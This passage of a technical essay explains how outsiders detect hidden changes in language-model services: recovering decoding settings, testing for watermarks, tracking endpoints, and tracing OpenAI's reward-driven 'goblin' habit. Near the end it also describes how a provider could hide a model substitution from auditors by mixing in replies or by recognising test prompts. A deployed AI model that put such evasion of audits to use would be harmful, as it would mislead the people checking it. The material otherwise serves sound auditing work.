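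A token bias adds a fixed number b to the score of a chosen token, which multiplies its odds by exp(b/T) in every context, where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, a bias of −3 on "small" divides its odds by about 20 and does not change the relative probabilities of the other words.

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the reply already contains. It makes a second "quiet" in a reply less likely but leaves the first as likely as before, so the share of replies that use the word twice should fall while the share that contain it barely changes. Some implementations also penalise words in the prompt, so the auditor should keep the target word out of the prompt.

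Tuning can shift a word's score by a different amount in each context. Suppose "tuberculosis" competes with one other answer in three contexts. The next table gives its odds before and after three kinds of change. The last column is an invented example of what tuning for medical caution might do.

| Context | Before | Temperature halved | Bias of −3 | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about a cough | 1 to 50 | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
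| List of lung diseases | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 40 | 1 to 6 |
| Sentence about Robert Koch | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 8 to 1 |

An auditor who asked only about coughs could not tell the bias from the tuning. The sentence about Koch distinguishes all three cases, because the odds rise in one, fall in another and stay the same in the third.

### Recovering the temperature

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, turn the ratio formula around to find an unknown temperature:

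T = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) / ln(pᵢ′ / pⱼ′)

Here p is the probability the model gives a token, and p′ is how often the service produces it. If the model makes one token twice as likely as another, and the service produces it four times as often as the other, T is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. The formula still works if the service also truncates but keeps both tokens, because truncation rescales their probabilities by the same factor.

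Once the temperature is known, a similar comparison gives p for top-p sampling. If a token should have a 45% probability at that temperature but appears in 50% of draws, the tokens that top-p sampling kept must have held about 90% of the probability. Naseh and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and four versions of GPT-3. The GPT-3 tests cost between $0.80 and $40. They chose the decoding settings themselves rather than testing a commercial product with secret settings.

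The method needs the model's own probabilities, which most services don't return. An auditor with samples from two dates can use the earlier frequencies in place of p, and the formula then gives the new temperature divided by the old one. A change in temperature is a good explanation if this ratio is roughly the same for many pairs of words in many contexts, but if the ratios differ by more than sampling error, something else has changed.

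### Recovering truncation from text alone

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover top-k and top-p settings from replies alone. The method uses a prompt with many roughly equally likely answers and counts how many different ones appear. If a prompt for random capital letters only ever produces ten of the 26, truncation may have removed the rest.

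For top-k, the prompts were "List of nouns chosen completely randomly:" and the same request for adverbs, each followed by 16 random examples. The program kept only the first word of each reply. It sampled 100 replies to each prompt at a time, up to 3,200, and stopped when both prompts had produced the same number of different words and each word had appeared at least twice. The number of different words is the estimate of k. If the k words that top-k allows were all equally likely, 2k ln k draws would usually be enough to see them all, or about 295 for k = 40. Real prompts make some words more likely than others, so they take more draws.

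The researchers tried this on 100 random values of k between 1 and 500 for each of four open models. Depending on the model, the estimate was exactly right 0% to 44% of the time and within 5 of the true value 71% to 81% of the time. They also report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, but these are too small to be average distances from k if a fifth or more of the estimates missed by over 5. The method worked best when k was below about 300.

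Top-p keeps a different number of words for each prompt, so counting the words that appear isn't enough to estimate p. The auditor also needs to know roughly how likely each word was before truncation. Suppose the prompt is "She came to visit in the month of", all twelve months are equally likely, and only ten ever appear. Nine months hold 75% of the probability and ten hold 83%, so p must lie between those figures. Ippolito and colleagues used this prompt and "The accident occurred on March", took the upper figure from each after 3,000 samples, and averaged the two.

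The accuracy of this method depends on the probabilities it assumes. When they came from the smallest GPT-2 model, the estimate of p was within 0.05 of the true value for 93% of settings on that model, 77% to 88% on three other open models, and 23% on GPT-3 Davinci. When they came from Davinci, the share rose to 51% on Davinci and fell to 7% or 8% on the other models.

The two kinds of truncation are easy to tell apart. Under top-k, two very different prompts produce the same number of distinct words, while under top-p the prompt with more plausible answers usually produces more. Neither detection method detects truncation that removes almost nothing, and some providers truncate very lightly. Anthropic, for example, has said that it typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999, and a method accurate to 0.05 can't distinguish either value from no truncation.

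For ChatGPT, the researchers rewrote the prompts as requests for a single word or number. Four prompts gave estimates of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, which average 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI could check these estimates, and the assumed probabilities came from whichever of five GPT-3 versions behaved most like ChatGPT.

One of the four prompts asked for the roll of a twenty-sided die, and ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation would explain this, but so would a model that gave the other six numbers low probabilities. If each of the six had a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 115 replies, the number used for this prompt, would contain none of them about half the time. A temperature below 1 could make the missing numbers that unlikely without any truncation, and the estimate of p does not account for this.

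Other causes can look like a decoding setting. A service that stores its replies or reuses its random seeds may answer a repeated prompt identically, as if it always chose the most probable token. If a provider spreads requests over five servers with different models, and each model always gives its top answer, the result can look like top-k sampling with k = 5.

### Watermarks

The equality tests described earlier often flagged watermarked models but could not show that a watermark was the cause. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) designed tests that can identify a watermark, one for each of three common watermark families.

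Red-green watermarking software uses a secret key and the last token or last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the score of every green token. At T = 1, raising the scores by 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. The lists change with the preceding tokens and don't depend on meaning, so "gem" might be green after "hidden" and red after "little". Over a large and varied text, much of the effect on a single word should average out. The effect on a set phrase doesn't average out if the lists depend only on the previous token, because "gem" then has the same colour every time it follows "hidden". A watermark could therefore make "hidden gem" more frequent without any tuning.

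To detect this, the auditor asks the model to finish a sentence with a random choice from four fruits. The sentence starts with words such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times. The repeated digit fills the stretch of text that determines the lists. Gloaguen and colleagues used ten openings and nine digits, with 100 replies to each combination. An ordinary model may prefer one fruit, but its preference shouldn't depend much on the digit. Under a watermark, some digits raise or lower the odds of that fruit with nearly every opening. A permutation test on the 90 combinations checks whether chance could explain the pattern. (A plain token bias would move all 90 by the same amount, so this test ignores it.)

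A fixed-sampling watermark does not change the model's probabilities. It replaces the random draws with a long secret sequence, starting at a random point in the sequence for each reply. The same prompt and starting point always give the same reply. With 256 starting points, 1,000 requests for a story should produce only about 251 different stories, and with 2,048 starting points about 791. An unwatermarked model should produce nearly 1,000. An auditor measuring variety could easily mistake the repeats for a narrowing of the model itself.

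Watermarks in the third family turn off when the recent tokens have appeared before. The test for them compares the model's choice between two fruits in a new context with its choice in a repeated one.

On seven open models, each test's median p-value was below 5% for every watermark it was meant to detect, except in two of the eight red-green settings on Qwen2-7B. It was never below 5% when the model had no watermark or had one from another family. Single runs were less reliable. The test for the third family detected one of the watermarks on Llama 2 13B in only 56% of runs.

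Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark (p-values ranged from 0.135 to 0.998). These models are now old, and a provider could have used a new kind of watermark that none of the tests would detect.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Software faults can change the output too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and early September 2025, while users complained that its Claude models had become worse.

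From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had far more trouble than others.

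The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors.

The third was a fault in sampling itself. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Any errors should have affected only the least likely of these, but a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips sometimes made the method drop the most probable token. In the café example, losing "quiet" would raise "small" from 30% to 75%. This is nearly the reverse of truncation, which removes the least probable tokens.

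In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that sampling at a temperature of zero sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In late August it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed, and this exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. It does not report what share of requests the sampling fault affected, and the 16% applies only to the routing fault.

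Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The sampling fault depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them at first with that day's traffic change.

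The second and third faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock. An outsider who found a difference between Anthropic's own service and Bedrock, on the same model and the same day, would have had a clue that the cause was the servers rather than new tuning.

### A filter outside the model

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Whenever one of these names came up, ChatGPT ended the chat with a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response".

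ChatGPT broke off and showed an error message when it reached one of the names, whereas a model that avoids a word usually writes around it. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API or its testing site for developers. Both facts suggest that the block was outside the model, and Ars Technica attributes it to a hard-coded filter that checks the output before the user receives it.

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The suppression of that name, at least, was unintended, and tuning did not cause it. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several other names still produced the error after OpenAI fixed this one.

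OpenAI's reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Ars Technica traces the filter to 2023, when Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley had also complained publicly about a false accusation. But the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as much the same speculation others had offered, and the Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter was known to have originated in the Hood settlement.

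### A procedure for an outsider

An auditor who can vary the temperature, the context and the host can combine these tests:

1. Send the same prompts by two routes, such as a company's app and its API, or two hosts of the same model. A change that appears on only one route probably comes from a filter, a system prompt, a setting or a fault on that route. For an open model, a local copy can serve as the second route.
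2. Set the temperature and truncation to the values used for the reference sample. If the change disappears, the provider has probably altered a default.
3. Raise the temperature. A word that top-k sampling has removed stays missing, because temperature doesn't alter the order of the tokens. A word that was only unlikely should return. (Under top-p it may return in either case, since a flatter distribution lets more tokens through.)
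4. Measure the target word and several controls in a dozen or more contexts, including some where the word is the favourite, and compare the odds as in the tuberculosis example.
5. Change the few words just before the target without changing the meaning, to look for a watermark. Compare first and later uses within a reply, to look for a repetition penalty.
6. Read the replies that stop early or contain a stock message.

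Still, some changes to the model produce the same text as a change in decoding. Doubling every score in the model's last layer has exactly the same effect as halving the temperature, so no test on outputs can separate the two. Preference tuning that favours typical answers can have nearly the same effect, as described earlier. Tuning could also lower one word's score by the same amount everywhere, which would look like a token bias applied in decoding.

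An instruction in the system prompt can suppress a word in some contexts and not others, just as tuning can. If a filter discards a reply containing the word and has the model generate another, the user sees no error message, only ordinary text without the word. Intermittent faults are also difficult to detect because a sample can miss them. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, an auditor who sends 100 independent requests has about a 45% chance of missing it.

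If outputs from two hosts change on the same day, this suggests a new version of the model, but the developer may also have sent both hosts new default settings. If a closed model has only one host and the user can't set the temperature, the auditor can vary only the prompt. Comparing contexts may still rule out a simple change in temperature or a token bias, but it can't distinguish tuning from a new system prompt.

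## What monitoring of live services and published text has found

Researchers have run tests like these on commercial services, sometimes every hour for months, and found many changes the providers had not announced. Others have looked for traces of language models in published writing, where a model's habits become visible if enough authors use it.

### Llama models on nine services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). Each endpoint was meant to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had released. The researchers compared each endpoint's output with that of the released weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and counted a test as a rejection only if the output differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half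 led to a rejection. These rules make false alarms unlikely but also make real differences harder to detect.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large, such as the MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights, which was about the same as between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The output of Perplexity's version also seemed less varied. In three published continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the same publisher and year every time, while Meta's weights gave two different answers and once gave none. A provider that used a lower temperature than requested could produce the same pattern.

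Groq's and Fireworks' versions of Llama-3.1 8B passed when the prompts were Wikipedia excerpts but failed when they were programming problems. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company disclosed that it used quantisation. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, though he did this work at Stanford. The team did not share its results with the providers before publication, so the study includes no confirmation or explanation from them.

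These results are out of date, since most people now use newer models. They also come from a single comparison with fixed weights, so they can't show when an endpoint began to differ.

### Hourly and daily tracking

An auditor has to keep testing to find out when a change happened. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They averaged the log-probability of each possible first token over 24 requests and compared it with the average over the next 24. Because they had no record of the real changes, they set a strict threshold for counting a difference as a change. It had to exceed a fixed minimum and be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

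They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

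All but three of the changes affected models with open weights, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But the rate of change was also higher for these models. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had 3 changes in 11.3 years of tracking, and the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. Published weights don't change, but a host can change the precision, software or hardware it uses to run them. Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts between tokens and text.

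No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers asked some of them in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Most services do not return log-probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues also tried border inputs on live services. They searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They monitored only 53 endpoints, taken from an earlier list, once a day for 23 days. Counting only shifts that lasted at least four days, they found changes on eight endpoints, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so this difference doesn't show that changes had become more frequent.

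Public records confirm one of the eight changes. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 it began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the switch silent despite the public announcement, presumably because software that requested the old model kept working. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the paper suggests, without confirmation from either company, that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done something similar.

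### Stability Monitor

An auditor has to find border inputs separately for each endpoint, and may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that sends the same prompts to every endpoint.

Each check uses 800 short requests, spread over the prompts. The software converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers, and the 800 lists form a "fingerprint" of the endpoint. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old replies X and the new replies Y:

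distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

This is closely related to the MMD but uses distances between replies instead of similarities. The software adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It also accumulates evidence across checks, much as the betting test does. When the evidence passes a threshold, the software records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

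Leshin and colleagues first tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the next check. A fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. Leshin and colleagues report no false alarms, though they tried only five kinds of change.

The clearest result on live services concerned Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the same model registered a change. A service could produce this result without any lasting change if it spread requests over different machines in proportions that varied with demand. DeepInfra is unlikely to have been replacing the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes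 it hard to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always unstable. They report no explanation from DeepInfra.

A month later, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, and Parasail confirmed it. The change came from moving the model to a different hardware provider after a machine failed, not from tuning or a new model.

These three trackers can show that an endpoint's behaviour changed and roughly when, but they use only the first token of each reply. Finding out which words or topics changed requires longer replies from before the change. An auditor who saves ordinary replies every week could split them at the date of an alarm and compare word counts before and after.

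### How mixing and rerouting hide a change

A provider can also make its changes harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a company that advertises one model but sends some requests to a cheaper one. If a share s of requests goes to the substitute, the auditor samples from the mixture

P_mixed = (1 − s) × P_advertised + s × P_substitute

If the provider replaces a share s of replies, the difference between this mixture and the advertised model is s times the full difference between the two models. The MMD depends on the square of the difference, so it is multiplied by s². If the provider replaces 20% of replies, the MMD is 4% of what it would be if the provider replaced them all, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

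Cai and colleagues simulated such mixing with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of replies came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. A substitute from an unrelated family would be easier to catch because its replies would differ more from the original model's. Providers may also mix models without meaning to deceive anyone. They may reroute requests when one model is overloaded, and Anthropic's routing fault mixed models by accident.

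Even an honest provider's outputs can differ measurably from those of a reference copy. Cai and colleagues found that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two instances of the same model could be quite large, even with a reputable provider. Raising the detection threshold to avoid false accusations makes small substitutions even harder to detect.

A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Fixed prompts are especially vulnerable because they can look unlike ordinary use, such as the letter "x" sent every hour. Changing the prompts would help, but an auditor tracking a closed model can compare new replies only with saved replies to the same prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating auditors differently would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that a provider caught doing it would suffer more than one that had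 failed to announce an update.

Providers can obstruct monitoring without targeting any particular auditor. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. Whatever the reason, this makes one-token checks more expensive. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

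### Excess words in scientific papers

Published text can show the effects of models on a much larger scale. If many scientists use language models to edit their papers, words that models use unusually often should become more common than expected from earlier trends. Excess-vocabulary studies measure this difference. They need enough papers from before such models were common, but no samples of a model's output.

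In an early study, Kobak and others examined 15 million PubMed abstracts and concluded that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026). An August 2026 update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, extends the method to the full text of about 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. It uses 379 marker words from the earlier study that can appear in a paper on any subject, such as "these", "potential" and "delves".

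Researchers calculated the share of abstracts containing each word, fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022, and extended it to 2025 to estimate the share expected if language models had not existed. For "these", the expected share in December 2025 was 33% and the actual share was 50%, an excess of 17 percentage points.

If β is the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, the observed frequency q is

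q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

where p_human and p_LLM are the word's frequencies in unassisted and assisted abstracts. Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

For "these", this is 0.17/0.67, so a model must have helped with at least 25% of the abstracts, provided the counterfactual is right.

A single word gives a weak bound because many assisted abstracts don't contain it. So Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest bound without too large a standard error. Nearly every paper contained at least one word from the best sets, so p_LLM, the share of assisted papers that contain one, had to be close to 1. They therefore treated the bound as an estimate.

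| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% figure includes papers in which a model helped with only part of the text. For passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimates were 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

Most of the gap between these figures and the earlier 13.5% arises because the new method goes beyond measuring the simple excess. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the older method to engineering abstracts and estimated 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. Those estimates also rise quickly, but they are not comparable with the new ones. Methods that, unlike these, rely on samples of model output are sensitive to how the samples are produced. Two of them gave 18% and 35% for computer-science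 abstracts from early 2024 because they used different prompts and models.

The new estimates depend heavily on the straight line used to predict how many papers would contain marker words without models' help. Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share of model-assisted papers to within two percentage points in simulations, but the simulations took human word use as known, so they did not test the line. With the word list they used to compare countries, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one marker, and they estimated that models had helped with 68% of papers. To produce that estimate, the line must have predicted that about 84% of papers would contain a marker without models' help. If the true figure were 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%.

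Some people may pick up words from model output and use them in their own writing, which would make the estimates too high, while others may avoid words that have become notorious. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that both effects are smaller than the effect of direct editing. They also cite a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. This supports the general scale of the estimates, but not the exact figures.

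### Model habits and user habits

Even a perfect counterfactual would not show that a model had changed. Rearranging the equation above gives

excess = β × (p_LLM − p_human)

so the excess depends both on how many authors use models and on how often assisted text contains the word. The 17-point excess for "these" could mean that 25% of abstracts were assisted and all of those contained the word. It could equally mean that 68% were assisted and about 58% of those contained it. If the excess doubled next year, a new model might be using the word more, or more authors might be using the same models.

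Authors also decide which of a model's words to keep. The frequency of "delve" in abstracts fell after people began to discuss it as a sign of machine writing, while less famous markers kept becoming more common, according to the review of earlier work in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). The published text would look much the same whether authors deleted the word, asked their models to avoid it, or switched to models that used it less.

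*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examines whether the pace and direction of change in more than 600,000 preprint abstracts shifted after 2022. Words became longer and abstracts scored as less readable across research fields. By its own account, the study can't show that language models caused the shift, because editing practices, translation tools and writing conventions may also have contributed.

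Narrowing of language is just as hard to attribute to a cause. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) linked the use of language models as writing assistants to a marked decline in linguistic diversity across four studies, some experimental and some observational. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), models preserve some markers of a writer's identity and weaken others, for reasons that need more research.

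When thousands of people ask the same model to polish their prose, their writing can become more alike even if the model's output distribution hasn't changed. This may have happened in the biomedical papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the share that contained a marker word rose from 79% to 95% in countries where most people are not native English speakers, but only from 92% to 96% in countries where most are.

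Software development provides a weaker but more specific example. In *Linguistic drift at the frontier*, a post on the software company Pydantic's blog, Pfaffenberger (2026) complains that Anthropic's Claude models have begun to call any point where two components meet a "seam". He counted GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) containing the word and found 8,149 in 2025 and 685,143 in 2026 up to 2 September, an 84-fold increase.

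The raw increase shows little about any model's vocabulary, because programming tools also wrote far more pull requests in 2026. A comparison within that year is more useful. Pull requests that mentioned Claude Code made up 12.5% of the total but 45% of those containing "seam". This made them about 5.7 times as likely as other pull requests to contain the word, though their descriptions may just be longer. Pull requests that mentioned Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also contained "seam" unusually often, so the habit may not be specific to Claude. Pfaffenberger suggests that other models pick up the word from Claude's existing code and notes.

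His weekly counts rose after several Claude releases, but new versions appeared so often that almost any increase would follow one. He had Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models he suspected, run the GitHub searches, though other people could repeat them. Testing whether a release made Claude use "seam" more would require comparing the word's frequency per thousand words in descriptions that the old and new versions wrote for similar tasks.

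## Tracing a change to its cause

Outsiders have often shown that a model's wording changed, but rarely why. One of the few detailed accounts of a cause comes from a developer, OpenAI, which explained in April 2026 how its models had come to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. The explanation relied on user traffic and training records that nobody outside the company could see.

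### The creature words at OpenAI

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says this did not look especially alarming at the time. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so the words may still have been rare. A rise from 4 to 11 uses per million, for example, is also a 175% increase.

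The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered optional personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

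so Nerdy responses contained mentions at about 78 times the rate of other responses. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without the personality.

A prompt for playful language might produce a few mentions of goblins without any special training. OpenAI therefore looked at its reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and reward signals score the attempts. It used Codex, its programming tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). With 21 datasets, such a reward would produce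 a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, and less often with more datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Adding a fixed amount to a word's score would have this effect, because it multiplies any small probability by about the same factor.

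The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a rewarded output that mentions a goblin trains the next model to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction for Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

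Willison (2026) posted this instruction on his blog on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee had searched the messages from his GPT-5.5 agents and found that one had used "goblin" several times in a single day, but it could not say why OpenAI had written the instruction. The table shows which parts of the investigation an outsider could have carried out.

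| Step | Finding | Possible for an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the words before and after a launch | "Goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% | Yes, with enough replies from both versions |
| Compare personalities | Nerdy had about 78 times the rate | Yes, by sending the same prompts under each personality, but not from ChatGPT's traffic |
| Compare rewards for outputs with and without the words | Higher with the words in 76.2% of datasets | No, this needs the training outputs and their rewards |
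| Track the words during training | Similar relative rise with and without the prompt | No, outsiders see only released versions |
| Search the fine-tuning data | Many examples with creature words | No, this needs the data |

An outsider who sent identical prompts to each personality could have made a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, because the questions would not have differed. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about games and fantasy, which would raise the count of goblins regardless of the model's own tendencies.

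### What the account does not explain

OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdy playfulness favoured goblins over other playful words, or describe how the reward produced its scores. If the reward came from a language model, it may have inherited the preference from that model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models and found that they inherit some of their preferences from the language models they are built from. The study concerns values rather than creatures, so it suggests only a possible kind of explanation. OpenAI also says that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case the reward may have strengthened an existing habit.

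The comparison of rewards didn't isolate the effect of the words either. An output that calls a software bug a "little goblin" is probably more playful throughout than one that doesn't, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so.

The parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt could also have come from another part of the training that favoured creature words in general, since that would have raised them both with and without the prompt. OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is plausible, especially given the rewards it found, but OpenAI does not report checking this by training a copy of the model without that reward.

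### How a slight preference can become a large change

A reward doesn't have to favour a word strongly to make it much more common. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual objective for preference tuning with a reward model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being tuned, π_ref is the model before this stage, and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. For any one prompt, the objective can be rearranged as

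J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Tuning can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. This is the rule behind the earlier example of typicality bias. For two answers a and b, the odds become

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

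The rewards come from human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

In the rater experiment described earlier, participants chose the text with more of the inflated words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that implies a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. With the penalty β at 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by exp(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8. The table shows the effect of other penalties on a kind of answer that made up 1% of the output before tuning.

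| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99% |

Training the next model on this one's outputs would compound the effect. If that model started with a share of 6.5%, the same reward and a penalty of 0.05 would raise it to about 32%.

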